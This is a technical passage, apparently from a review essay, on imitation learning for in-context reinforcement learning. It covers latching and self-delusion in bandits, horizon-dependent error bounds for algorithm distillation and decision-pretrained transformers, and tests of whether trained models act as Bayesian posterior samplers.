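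For the same reason, the bias remains however expressive the model is and however much data it has, as Ortega and colleagues point out. A trainer also can't construct the missing examples from old demonstrations. When the learner departs from a recorded episode, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with the learner's action may come from a different task, in which that action was right. To get further with demonstrations alone, the trainer has to assume something about what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues instead propose counterfactual teaching, in which the trainer asks the expert what to do on the learner's histories.

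### Sharp transitions, and where they fall

Swamy and colleagues ran both learners on five-armed causal bandits across a range of expert and feedback error rates, with 100 trials of 2,000 steps per setting. The on-policy learner matched the expert at every feedback error rate except exactly 50 per cent, where the feedback carries no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and failed badly in others, and a small change in either error rate could make the difference. In the failing settings, it picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, a behaviour called latching. Even after 2,000 steps, it was right in only one episode out of five, the rate expected by chance.

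The learners in this experiment were exact Bayesian calculations, not trained networks, so the experiment shows that the inference alone can cause latching, even without poor fitting or scarce data. It isn't evidence of how often trained transformers latch.

The paper gives no formula for where the transitions fall, but one follows from its posterior. (The derivation below is not Swamy and colleagues'.) Suppose the learner keeps pulling a wrong arm, and compare the odds of that arm with those of the correct one. Under the off-policy posterior, each pull multiplies the odds by two factors:

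1. The action contributes $(1-\epsilon_{exp})(K-1)/\epsilon_{exp}$, because the expert pulls the correct arm that many times as often as any given wrong one. In the example this is 36.
2. The feedback contributes $\epsilon_{obs}/(1-\epsilon_{obs})$ if it is negative and the inverse if it is positive. In the example these are 1/4 and 4.

A failed pull therefore multiplies the odds in favour of that arm by 9. A failure lowers those odds only if the feedback factor outweighs the action factor, which here requires a feedback error rate below 1/37, or 2.7 per cent.

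Occasional false positives help the wrong arm too. It receives negative feedback a fraction $1-\epsilon_{obs}$ of the time, so the logarithm of the odds changes per pull by an average of

$$\Delta = \log\frac{(1-\epsilon_{exp})(K-1)}{\epsilon_{exp}} \;-\; (1-2\epsilon_{obs})\,\log\frac{1-\epsilon_{obs}}{\epsilon_{obs}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, confidence in the wrong arm tends to grow for as long as the learner keeps pulling it. If $\Delta$ is negative, the failures eventually lower that confidence. In the example, $\Delta = 3.58 - 0.83 = 2.75$. The transitions are sharp because only the sign of $\Delta$ matters in the long run, and even a small average change adds up over 2,000 steps.

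One correction is necessary before applying this to the experiment. Swamy and colleagues made their learners stray from the chosen arm as often as the expert errs, so a latched learner occasionally pulled the correct arm and got good news from it. Including those pulls raises the threshold:

| Expert's error rate | Highest feedback error rate at which failures win, if the learner only repeats the wrong arm | The same, if the learner also strays as often as the expert errs |
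|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 13% | 20% |

At an error rate of 80 per cent, the expert is equally likely to pull any of the five arms, whichever is correct. The action factor is then 1, and the off-policy learner works wherever the feedback is informative. This agrees with the finding that noisier experts widened the range of feedback error rates in which the off-policy learner succeeded. Swamy and colleagues attribute that finding to the distribution ratio, since a noisier expert's histories look more like a learner's. A more direct reading, based on the formula, is that a noisier expert's actions reveal less about the task.

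Ortega and colleagues use a five-armed bandit whose expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm gives a reward with probability 0.75, and the others with probability 0.25. If the learner treats its own actions as evidence, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best by 6 and a failure multiplies them by 1/3, so each failed pull doubles the odds. They show three runs of twenty steps with past actions treated as evidence and three with them treated as interventions. The learner that conditioned on its actions settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, and in one of those it pulled arm 3 nineteen times for five rewards. The learner that treated its actions as interventions tried more arms early on and had moved to the best one by the end of every run. Six short runs are weak evidence, but the results match the formula's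 predictions.

### The price of early guesses

Swamy and colleagues also prove a result that covers learners other than exact Bayesian ones. It concerns tasks in which a long enough history eventually reveals what the expert knew. In such tasks a learner has to guess at first, and the interesting question is whether the guesses matter in the long run. Their measure is the average gap in reward per step between the expert and the learner. As the horizon grows, the gap is at most

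$$H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty) \quad \text{for on-policy learners,} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t) + \delta_{\text{off}}(t)\big) \quad \text{for off-policy learners.}$$

$H$ bounds how much performance the expert loses in recovering from one arbitrary mistake, as does Ross and colleagues' $u$. $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ is the error that remains late in a run on the learner's own histories. $\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ is the error on the expert's histories, and $\delta_{\text{off}}(t)$ is the part of it due to information that the history hasn't yet revealed. Early guesses drop out of the average on the left but all stay in the sum on the right.

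An upper bound that includes early errors doesn't prove that early errors do lasting harm. To show such harm, Swamy and colleagues use a task with a cliff, where the learner steps off at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$ and earns nothing afterwards. Its error rate falls to zero, but the sum of its errors grows without limit. They then add up the chances of falling as if the learner could fall more than once, and conclude that the average gap also grows without limit, which is impossible when rewards are bounded. A weaker conclusion still holds. The chance of still being on the cliff after $t$ steps is $1/(t+1)$, so over 1,000 steps the learner collects less than 1 per cent of the expert's reward.

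The learner can observe everything in the cliff task, so the task is an example of unrecoverable error and has no bearing on self-delusion. A learner that mistakes its own actions for evidence can suffer lasting harm, as in the bandit task, but early errors can also cause lasting harm without that mistake, as in the cliff task.

Swamy and colleagues tested trained networks on two simulated robots, each of which has to run at a target speed that changes from episode to episode. The expert knows the target. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the learner gets a signal for whether it is above or below the target. On Ant, which has four legs, the learner gets no information about the target until step 200. They trained behaviour cloning on 25 demonstrations and compared it with DAgger, which has the expert label the learner's own runs. They tested two versions of each method, one that takes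 only the current state as input and one that takes the last five states and four actions.

In both tasks, behaviour cloning earned less reward with the history than without it. DAgger had no such sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions on its own runs better when given the history.

The first 200 steps of Ant come close to isolating the mechanism. The target affects the expert's behaviour and the reward, but not how the robot's body responds to a command, and the learner doesn't see the reward. In a demonstration, the learner can therefore infer the target only from how fast the expert is running. In deployment, the same inputs show the learner's own speed, which carries no information about the target. However, the experiment covers only two tasks, with four training runs per method, and a history of five steps is very short for in-context learning. Latching can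 also arise for a different reason.

### Confusion without a secret

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes self-delusion, which it calls causal delusion, from causal confusion. The standard example of causal confusion is a car whose camera view includes the brake light on its own dashboard. The light is on at most steps where the driver brakes, so an imitator may learn to brake whenever the light is on. Swamy and colleagues cite reports dating back to 2006 of latching in the steering, braking and acceleration of driving systems.

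The two failures look alike from outside, but they differ in what would cure them. The road hazard that made the driver brake may be in plain view of the camera, in which case a policy that responds to the hazard fits the records at least as well as one that responds to the light. The trainer then has to get the model to learn the better of two rules. In self-delusion there is no better rule to find, because the model that latches is the one that fits the records best. (*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* fits both into one framework by treating the hazard as a hidden cause, which it is if the camera misses it.)

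The model that copied UCB and then repeated a wrong pull at step 3 was a case of confusion, because UCB had no information that the model lacked and the rule "pull the arm that gave a reward" was available to the model.

Recent work on robots shows that solving a hidden-cause problem doesn't eliminate drift. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, put a simulated ant in a maze with wind. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs, and the wind changes between training and deployment. Methods that treated all the inputs as reliable had a success rate near zero. Behaviour cloning restricted to inputs that the wind doesn't contaminate did much better, but its success relative to the expert fell from 88.9 per cent in a medium maze (about 300 steps) to 71.2 per cent in a large one (about 700). With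 a humanoid robot, in runs of over 1,000 steps, it was 30.8 per cent. Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to compounding error, though the humanoid is also harder to control, so length can't account for all of the last drop. The misleading signal in these experiments comes from a sensor, not from the learner's own past actions, so the problem is related to self-delusion but isn't an instance of it.

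### Sources that act only on the history

Everything so far has relied on an expert with information that the history doesn't contain. Take that away and the difference between the two posteriors disappears. If the source chooses its action from the history $h_t$ alone, then

$$P(a_t \mid \theta, h_t) = P(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The right-hand side is the same for every $\theta$, so it cancels in the normalised posterior. Whether the model treats the action as evidence makes no difference, because the action contains no evidence beyond the history.

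Algorithm distillation from UCB meets this condition as long as the model reads the complete history, because UCB computes each pull from past pulls and payoffs alone. However well the model imitates UCB, the training records contain no expert with extra information whose actions the model could confuse with its own.

Lee and colleagues state the condition explicitly for the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) and call it compliance, which means that each action in the recorded history may depend on the task only through what came before it. They prove that all compliant ways of collecting histories lead to the same ideal model if they can produce the same histories, so a random policy and Thompson sampling would do equally well. The privileged expert's knowledge does no harm because it affects only the labels. An ideal DPT model draws correct inferences from its own pulls even if it was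 trained only on random ones.

The condition is easy to break by accident. Lee and colleagues trained a second bandit model, DPT-Exp, on histories that gave extra weight to the best arm instead of an arbitrary one, to imitate datasets that include expert behaviour. How often an arm appeared was therefore related to its quality. DPT-Exp did better than the original model on finished datasets with a share of expert data. Lee and colleagues note that its training data violates compliance, but they tested it only on datasets of this kind. The posterior analysis predicts that if DPT-Exp had to collect its own history, it would treat its own frequent pulls of an arm as evidence of that arm's quality, and so be prone to latching. This prediction is an inference from their theorem and has not been tested.

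The theorem assumes that the trained model matches the ideal one on every history. Chen and colleagues tested DPT models in three kinds of bandit for properties that any exact Bayesian sampler must have. Histories with the same relevant totals, such as two orderings of the same pulls, should lead to the same action probabilities. The current probabilities should also equal the average of the later ones over continuations that the model itself generates. They could test this second property only on variants that also predict rewards. The models consistently violated both properties, even when their performance closely tracked Thompson sampling, and an architecture that ignores order didn't remove the violations.

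So the guarantee against confounding is an idealisation. However, failing these tests doesn't imply latching, and passing them doesn't rule it out. Swamy and colleagues' off-policy learner would be unaffected by the order of its pulls, and it would pass the test on its own continuations because the rewards it generated would also follow its mistaken posterior.

In tasks with states, Lee and colleagues' theory has the model treat its own actions as an expert's on purpose. Within an episode, the model conditions on the actions it has already taken as if they were optimal for the true task. Having headed for one corner of a dark room, it then infers that the goal is probably in that corner, and keeps going. That is latching, but only for one episode, and it reproduces posterior sampling exactly: the algorithm draws one hypothesis about the task and acts on it until the episode ends. Afterwards,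 the episode joins the record of past interactions, where only the outcomes count as evidence. A learner that drew a new hypothesis at every step might wander back and forth and never reach a distant corner. (The DPT that Lee and colleagues actually ran in these tasks omits this extra conditioning.)

Even when a source has private information, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible if the learner can infer a lot about the task from its observations, and large if those observations are ambiguous and the learner can't gather more. They apply this to language models, whose training text comes from people who knew things that aren't in the text. If a model writes the second word of a sentence and a person writes the third, only the third is evidence about what the person has in mind.

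### Truncated histories

Laskin and colleagues define the source in algorithm distillation (AD) as a function of its entire history, which would exclude confounding. But their model reads only a segment of that history, so the source's earlier experience is hidden information, and its recent actions reveal some of it. Purposeful movement in the segment, for example, suggests that the source had already learned where the goal was. Chen and colleagues describe AD similarly, as Bayesian imitation in which the hidden variable is the source's stage of training. Neither group says that truncation brings self-delusion back. That conclusion follows from combining the training procedure with the compliance condition, and a small example shows how it could happen.

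Suppose a source alternates for ten steps between two arms that succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time, then keeps to the one that succeeded more often for the remaining 990. A model learns to predict the second action in random two-step segments. In about 99 per cent of segments the source pulls the same arm twice, even when the first pull fails. In deployment, the model picks its first arm at random and, after a failure, repeats it with a probability of about 0.99. The source persisted with an arm it had chosen on the basis of at least ten pulls, whereas the model persists with one it chose without any evidence. With the complete history, the model could have worked out that it was at step 2 and switched.

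Longer segments reduce the problem because they contain more outcomes and omit less of the source's experience. Ortega and colleagues remark that a truncated context can be a good approximation if it is long enough. In Laskin and colleagues' experiments, the model needed two to four episodes of context to learn a near-optimal in-context algorithm. This result is consistent with that account, but also with their own explanation that shorter contexts contain too little improvement to copy.

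A longer context wouldn't have removed all the hidden information in those experiments. For the grid tasks, the source algorithm ran 100 actors in parallel. Each actor benefited from what the other 99 had found, but Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately, so its record left out those findings. In another variant, they kept only every tenth episode. These gaps violate compliance, and Laskin and colleagues credit them with making AD faster than its source, because the recorded behaviour improves more from one episode to the next than the recorded experience would justify.

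AD nevertheless learned to solve these tasks, and the latching formula suggests why. Rewards in the grid tasks contain no noise, so the feedback error rate is zero. A single failure then outweighs any amount of confidence drawn from past actions, as long as the source sometimes errs and the failure is still in the context. The main experiments don't combine noisy rewards with a source that learned from unrecorded experience, which would be the risky case. The ten-armed bandit experiment used UCB, which has no private information if the context covers all 100 pulls.

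The closest parallel to the prize and the frog in these experiments is a baseline called expert distillation, which has the same design as AD but trains only on expert behaviour. It failed to explore in most settings. When Laskin and colleagues started it off with data from a partly trained source in Dark Room, it improved slightly and then levelled off, whereas AD continued to near-optimal performance. A model would behave this way if it treated the actions in its context as an expert's, but also if it had no examples of search in its training data, since expert records contain few failures and almost no recovery from them.

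## The view that imitating whole histories well is enough

A perfect copy of the source algorithm would produce histories like the source's own, so there would be no mismatch between the histories it was trained on and those it acts on. Real copies are imperfect, but the optimistic view is that a good enough copy does nearly as well as a perfect one. This leaves open how good the copy has to be as the horizon grows.

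### A bound for copied algorithms

Lin and colleagues prove a bound that covers both training recipes. Let $f$ be the algorithm that collected the histories and $g$ the algorithm that an ideal model would learn from the targets. In algorithm distillation (AD), $g$ is $f$ itself. In the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), $g$ is Thompson sampling. With $n$ recorded histories and rewards no larger than 1 in size, the expected total rewards of the trained model and of $g$ differ, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most

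$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal{N}$ is roughly the number of distinguishable models the architecture can express. The capacity of the model class is $\log \mathcal{N}$. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$, measures how far the best of these models falls short of $g$.

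The remaining factor is the distribution ratio,

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{histories from } g}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g(a_t\mid H_t)}{f(a_t\mid H_t)}\right].$$

The ratio is computed by running $g$, dividing the probability that $g$ gave each of its actions by the probability that $f$ would have given it, multiplying these fractions over the whole history, and averaging over histories. It is needed because training controls the model's errors on $f$'s histories, while the proof uses the model's errors on $g$'s histories. Moving from $g$'s histories to the model's own introduces another factor of $T$, much as in the quadratic bound.

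In AD, $f$ and $g$ are the same algorithm, so every fraction is 1 and so is the ratio. The bound keeps the model from doing much worse than its source, but also from doing much better. Lin and colleagues point out that if the source is a bad learner, no number of records will make the model a good one.

For DPT the ratio can be very large. Suppose $f$ picks among five arms at random and $g$ always picks one particular arm. Each step multiplies the ratio by 5, so after ten steps it is about 9.8 million, and the trainer would need 9.8 million times as many histories to get the same guarantee. If $g$ is Thompson sampling instead, the factor is smaller at first, because Thompson sampling also spreads its first pulls over all the arms, but it approaches 5 as the algorithm settles on one. Wang and colleagues note that the ratio can grow exponentially with $T$, which makes the bound useless. Collecting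 the histories with a better algorithm can lower the ratio.

Even with a ratio of 1, the bound still contains the factor $T^2$. Doubling the horizon requires sixteen times as many histories to keep the same bound, and more if capacity also grows. This appears to be the pessimists' quadratic rate, with a statistical estimate in place of the error per step.

### Counting histories instead of steps

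Foster and colleagues get rid of much of this dependence for ordinary behaviour cloning. They assume that the trainer minimises log loss, the loss that both recipes use, and that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the expert (this is called realizability). If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the reward lost relative to the expert is at most

$$8B\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

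where $B$ is the largest total reward that a run can earn. The horizon doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 1.4 per cent of $B$. If the only reward is a single 1 for reaching a goal, that is 0.014 whether the run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can pay 1, then $B = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, but not to its square.

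This is compatible with the attainable quadratic worst case because an error rate per step doesn't specify how the errors are distributed across runs. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent over runs of 1,000 steps, the average loss is at most 1 if all the errors fall in one run out of a thousand. If they fall independently, 63 per cent of runs contain at least one error, and the average loss can reach several hundred.

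Log loss is sensitive to the difference because it adds up over a history. A model that gives the right action a probability of 99.9 per cent at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of reproducing the whole history. Its loss is 0.001 per step but about 1 per history, compared with 0 for a perfect copy. Twenty recorded histories are about 500 million times more likely under the perfect copy. The bandit model that slips with a probability of 0.1 per cent and then repeats its mistake for ever is a model of this kind. It lost 368 out of 1,000 in use, but maximum-likelihood training would never select it if a perfect copy were among the candidates.

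The proof replaces the per-step error with the probability that two policies disagree anywhere in a run. This probability is the same whichever policy is acting, since the two produce the same run until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore does not increase it. Foster and colleagues show that log loss controls this probability, and that the loss of reward is at most $B$ times the probability.

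They also tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider, using runs of different lengths. They rescaled the rewards so that length alone couldn't change them. As runs got longer, the learner's shortfall stayed about the same on Walker2d and fell slightly on BeamRider. Performance was also largely independent of length in a simplified language-generation experiment, though those results were less clear.

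A randomised expert is harder to copy. One wrong prediction is enough to rule out a candidate when the expert is deterministic, but telling a 60 per cent habit from a 62 per cent habit takes many observations. The leading term of the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its reward. It is zero for a deterministic expert and small for one that randomises only among nearly equal options. At worst it is $B^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the slower rate in general.

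Their result carries over to AD if one treats the entire history so far as the state. (This step is an inference, and it requires a source that acts on the history alone.) Writing $C$ for capacity, leaving out constants and logarithms, and letting every step pay up to 1, the two analyses compare as follows:

| | Deterministic source, such as UCB | Randomised source, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | $T^2\sqrt{C/n}$ | $T^2\sqrt{C/n}$ |
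| Foster and colleagues | $T\,C/n$ | $T\sqrt{C/n}$ |
| Histories needed when $T$ doubles, under the lower row's bound | 2 times as many | 4 times as many |

So at least one factor of $T$ in Lin and colleagues' theorem seems to come from adding up errors step by step and isn't a property of in-context learners.

### Where the horizon comes back

All of these figures are for a fixed $C$. If a policy class has separate parameters for every step, its capacity grows in proportion to $T$, and Foster and colleagues' bound for a deterministic expert becomes quadratic again. A transformer uses the same weights at every step, so they expect the better rate to apply to it.

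But an in-context learner's input gets longer, and a class that could respond arbitrarily to every history would be enormous. With two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 349,525 different histories that a learner might face in its first ten decisions. The bound is informative only if the class is far smaller than this unrestricted class and still contains the source.

Lin and colleagues work out how large a transformer suffices to imitate LinUCB, a version of UCB for arms described by known features. In their construction, the number of layers grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and the capacity is at most about $T^{3.5}$. With that capacity, the imitation term in their theorem grows as $T^{3.75}/\sqrt{n}$. LinUCB's own regret grows only as about $\sqrt{T}$, so to keep imitation error from dominating, the number of histories $n$ has to grow as $T^{6.5}$, or about ninetyfold each time the horizon doubles.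 With Foster and colleagues' rate for randomised sources, it has to grow about twenty-threefold per doubling.

These are upper limits from one explicit construction, and a much smaller network may be enough. UCB in a plain bandit needs only a count and a total for each arm, however long the history. For tasks with states, the depth of Lin and colleagues' construction depends on the length of an episode but not on the number of episodes, though its width grows with both. Nobody has shown how fast capacity *must* grow, so the theory doesn't settle whether an in-context learner can achieve the horizon-free rate in practice.

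Realizability is the more fragile assumption. In Lin and colleagues' bound, a misfit of $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ can reduce reward by up to $T^2\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}$, however much data there is. At $T = 1{,}000$ and with $c = 1$, keeping that loss below one unit of reward would require a misfit below one part in a trillion. AD as Laskin and colleagues practise it also violates the assumption, because the model reads only a segment of the history and the source's choices depended on more than that segment.

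Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the model class contains the expert, and plain behaviour cloning works given enough demonstrations. In the middle regime, the model class doesn't contain the expert, but the demonstrations cover the situations the learner will reach, so a simulator can correct the shift without further help from the expert. In the hard regime, neither condition holds, and the learner needs the expert's answers for the states it reaches. A model that copies UCB is in either the easy regime or the hard one, because UCB's records contain no history with a slip in it and so don't cover what the model will see after a slip. Spencer and colleagues also found that the usual benchmarks for imitation learning belong to the easy regime, which is a reason not to read too much into the results on Walker2d.

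Both theorems also assume that training finds the best-fitting model, but neither shows that gradient descent would. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) prove a local convergence result for a simplified transformer trained to mimic a teacher's learning updates. If the training tasks are varied enough and training starts near the solution, the weights converge exponentially fast to ones that carry out the teacher's update. Transformers they trained on randomly generated tasks recovered the predicted weights and performed well on new tasks.

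### The best prediction on every history

DPT has no such protection from its distribution ratio, but there is another argument for optimism about it. Consider the Bayes-optimal predictor, which takes a history $H$, works out how probable each task is given $H$, and gives the answer with the lowest expected loss:

$$\mathrm{Alg}^*(H) = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a, a^*)\mid H\big].$$

Wang and colleagues point out that because this is the best answer to each history separately, it is also the best answer to any mixture of histories. Changing the policy that collects the data changes how common each history is, but not the best answer to it. The ideal model for random histories is therefore also ideal for histories the model produces itself.

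The model class must contain $\mathrm{Alg}^*$, the data must be unlimited, and the policy that collects the histories must meet Lee and colleagues' compliance condition.

Even then, the argument has a gap. $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ minimises the training loss, but so does any other function that agrees with it on the histories that occur in training. Such a function can behave arbitrarily on other histories. The model that copied UCB had this problem after its wrong pull at step 3, and unlimited data from UCB wouldn't have solved it.

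DPT's random histories avoid this in principle, because a random policy can produce any sequence of pulls. But a policy that picks uniformly among five arms will begin a history by pulling the same arm twenty times in a row only about once in 19 trillion attempts, whereas a competent learner might do it routinely. Lee and colleagues make such histories much more common by giving extra weight to one arm. With finite data, a history that is possible in training may still never appear there, and what the model does on it then depends on how the network generalises.

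### A perfect predictor that never learns

Suppose the network does generalise perfectly. It can still fail, as Wang and colleagues show with an example about pricing. A seller sets a price $a$ at each step and observes demand, which includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are two equally likely markets:

| | Average demand at price $a$ | Best price | Revenue at best price | Revenue at 1.50 |
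|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market 1 | $2 - a$ | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Market 2 | $0.8 - 0.2a$ | 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The model is trained to predict the best price under squared error. The Bayes-optimal prediction is the average of the two best prices, weighted by their probabilities, so the model starts with a price of 1.50. At that price, average demand is 0.5 in both markets, and any demand the seller observes is equally likely in either. The probabilities therefore stay at one half, and the next price is 1.50 again. Because the price never changes, regret keeps growing by 0.25 per step in market 1 and by 0.05 per step in market 2.

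(They also give a bandit version, with rewards $a_1$ in one task and $a_2$ in the other and both coordinates between −1 and 1. As stated, that version has a flaw, since the action $(1, 1)$ is optimal in both tasks. Restricting actions to a disc of radius 1 repairs it.)

This linear regret does not come from compounding error. The model makes the best possible prediction at every step, including on its own histories, and the loss per step never rises. It also interprets its own actions correctly, since its probabilities of one half are correct. The regret arises because the training loss rewards predicting the best action well, but not choosing actions that reveal it. An experiment could separate the two failures by running the Bayes-optimal predictor alongside the trained model. The difference in reward between them is due to imperfect imitation, including any compounding. The difference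 in reward between the predictor and the best action is due to not knowing the task, and better imitation would not reduce it.

The example depends on the loss and on continuous actions. If the seller could charge only 1 or 2 and the model were trained with log loss, it would assign each price a probability of one half and sample a price from that distribution. Average demand differs between the markets by 0.4 at either price, so every sale would be informative, and about forty sales would typically give odds of 25 to 1 in favour of the true market. Choosing prices this way is Thompson sampling, which is why DPT explores in ordinary bandits.

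Imperfect imitation can even help. A model that charges 1.60 by mistake sees average demands that differ by 0.08 between the markets. That is a weak signal, worth only a twenty-fifth as much per sale as a price of 1 or 2, but it moves the probabilities off one half and hence the price off 1.50, after which the seller learns faster. Wang and colleagues turn this into a bound on regret of the form

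$$O\!\left(\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\,T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}}\right)$$

for $k$ possible tasks. $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ is the most reward per step that the model's deviations from $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ cost, and $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ is the least information per step that its actions yield. They never saw linear regret in their own experiments. In a linear bandit with four possible tasks, their transformer's actions approached the best action faster than those of the exact posterior average.

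Some departures from the ideal are the only exploration the learner does, so a departure is not necessarily a loss that will grow.

### Trained models on their own histories

Experiments also support the optimistic view, beginning with AD's original results from 2022. In their main tests, Laskin and colleagues started the model with an empty context, so it read only its own history. In a ten-armed bandit with 100 pulls, AD learned reliably on tasks like those in training, where the good arm had an odd number 95 per cent of the time. It also did nearly as well as its source, UCB, when the good arm had an even number 95 per cent of the time.

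The grid tasks are a harder test of endurance. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes, or 20,000 steps in Dark Room, and Laskin and colleagues averaged over 100 runs. A model that had a 0.1 per cent chance of slipping at each step, and never recovered from a slip, would have about two chances in a billion of completing such a run without one. AD's returns rose and then stayed high. On Dark Room and its variants, they ended level with those of RL², which Laskin and colleagues used as an approximate upper limit. RL² trains its network by having it act in the tasks for a billion steps. In a version with a hidden key and a hidden door, AD was near-optimal even though it had been trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible tasks. In Watermaze, a 3D maze presented to the agent as images, AD came within 13 per cent of RL².

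So AD must recover from most of its mistakes, at least in tasks with noise-free rewards and a context short enough for old mistakes to drop out. The experiments can't rule out mild compounding, because the source algorithms ended slightly ahead of AD and we can't tell from the return curves whether that gap comes from compounding or from ordinary imitation error.

Results are similar for much larger models. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a DPT with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings. The actions are continuous, so the model generates each one by gradually transforming random noise. Polubarov and colleagues ran the model online, starting from an empty context, and offline, with a fixed context of 2,500 steps of an expert's behaviour in the task.

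They scored each run on a scale where 0 is a random policy's performance and 100 per cent is the expert's. On the training tasks, the expert's history raised the score in all ten domains, but by only 4.1 per cent on average. On 46 tasks the model had not seen in training, online runs matched offline runs in eight domains and fell behind in two, both involving robotic manipulation.

If self-generated histories seriously harmed performance, the gap should be much larger than 4.1 per cent. The gap also reflects more than compounding error, since an expert's history contains information about the task that a new learner has to discover for itself. Polubarov and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to limited exploration.

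The experiment is a weaker test than it appears, for two reasons. In four of the domains, the model performed almost as well as the expert from the first episode, so it seems to have identified the task from its observations and barely needed the history. The domain scores are also interquartile means, which discard the best and worst quarters of the results. This makes the average steadier, but a collapse in one run out of ten would barely affect it, and the theory of compounding error predicts rare collapses.

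Polubarov and colleagues also found that the model's distribution over actions narrowed as they gave it more of an expert's history. They note that this is consistent with posterior sampling, but the distribution would also narrow in a learner that wrongly treats its own actions as evidence.

### Testing for posterior sampling

Chen and colleagues tested DPT models for two properties that are directly relevant to the claim that a trained DPT behaves like the Bayes-optimal predictor on every history.

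Their invariance test changes a history in a way that wouldn't affect a Bayesian's conclusions, then compares the model's action probabilities before and after. One change sorts the pulls from lowest to highest reward. The other replaces each reward with its arm's average plus fresh noise, while keeping that average the same. They used 5,000 histories for each test, from bandits with normally distributed rewards, bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, and linear bandits.

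Their martingale test has the model continue a history, generating both actions and rewards, and compares its average later probabilities with its current ones. For a Bayesian the two should match, because it can't expect data it generated itself to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. For each kind of bandit, they took one starting history of each length and generated 5,000 continuations.

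Of the two variants that also predict rewards, DPT′ learns to predict the best arm and that arm's reward, while GDPT learns to predict the next pull and reward in histories from Thompson sampling, which makes it close to AD. Every invariance test of the three models rejected the hypothesis of Bayesian behaviour, as did every martingale test of DPT′ and 78 of the 80 martingale tests of GDPT.

Some of these rejections are more informative than others. In the normally distributed bandit, training rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 around each arm's mean, while the replacement noise has a standard deviation of almost 0.6. No bandit would in practice produce a history sorted by reward, either. The invariance tests thus use histories on which training did not determine the model's answers. They refute the claim that the model is Bayesian on *every* history, but they are weaker evidence about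 whether it is Bayesian on the histories that arise in use.

Judging from Chen and colleagues' description of DPT′, its martingale test may have a deeper problem. The model generates the reward that an arm would give if it were the best arm, then treats the result as an ordinary pull. Before any data, an arm in their bandit has a mean reward of 0.5 on average, but the best of five averages 0.83. Even a perfectly trained DPT′ would therefore generate rewards that are too high and become more confident in whichever arm it had picked. GDPT doesn't have this problem because it learned from ordinary pulls, so its 78 rejections are the better evidence.

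### How large are the violations?

Many of the p-values are below $10^{-100}$, and some are below $10^{-300}$. These numbers are tiny partly because the samples are large. The test statistic is

$$T^2_{\text{Hotelling}} = N\,\bar Z^{\top} S^{-1}\bar Z,$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average change in the action probabilities, $S$ is the covariance of the changes and $N$ is 5,000. For a fixed size of effect, the statistic grows in proportion to $N$, and the p-value shrinks roughly exponentially with it. Dividing by $N$ and taking the square root gives a standardised effect size that doesn't depend on the sample. The following values come from applying this to Chen and colleagues' p-values:

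| Test | p-value | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for rejection with five arms | 0.05 | 0.044 |
| GDPT, 0-or-1 rewards, a martingale test that did not reject | 0.099 | 0.039 |
| GDPT, 0-or-1 rewards, a martingale test that did | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| DPT, linear bandit, 25 of its own pulls, rewards replaced | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.08 |
| DPT, 0-or-1 rewards, 50 of its own pulls, sorted | $5\times10^{-80}$ | 0.27 |
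| DPT, normal rewards, 50 pulls by a random policy, sorted | $3\times10^{-112}$ | 0.32 |
| Smallest p-values given, with five arms | below $10^{-300}$ | above 0.53 |

(The p-values rely on a large-sample approximation that nobody should trust as a probability at $10^{-112}$, but it is fine for recovering the statistic.)

An effect of 0.32 means that no arm's probability shifted on average by more than 0.32 standard deviations of its own shifts. This is conventionally a small to medium effect, though a p-value of $10^{-112}$ may suggest a much larger one. Converting the effect into a change in probability requires the standard deviation, because the same p-value is compatible with small or large changes. If the shifts from sorting the history have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average shift is at most about 0.6 points. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the average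 shift could be about 6 points.

The tests can also miss large deviations. They measure the average change, so a model whose probabilities jumped by 30 points in random directions would pass.

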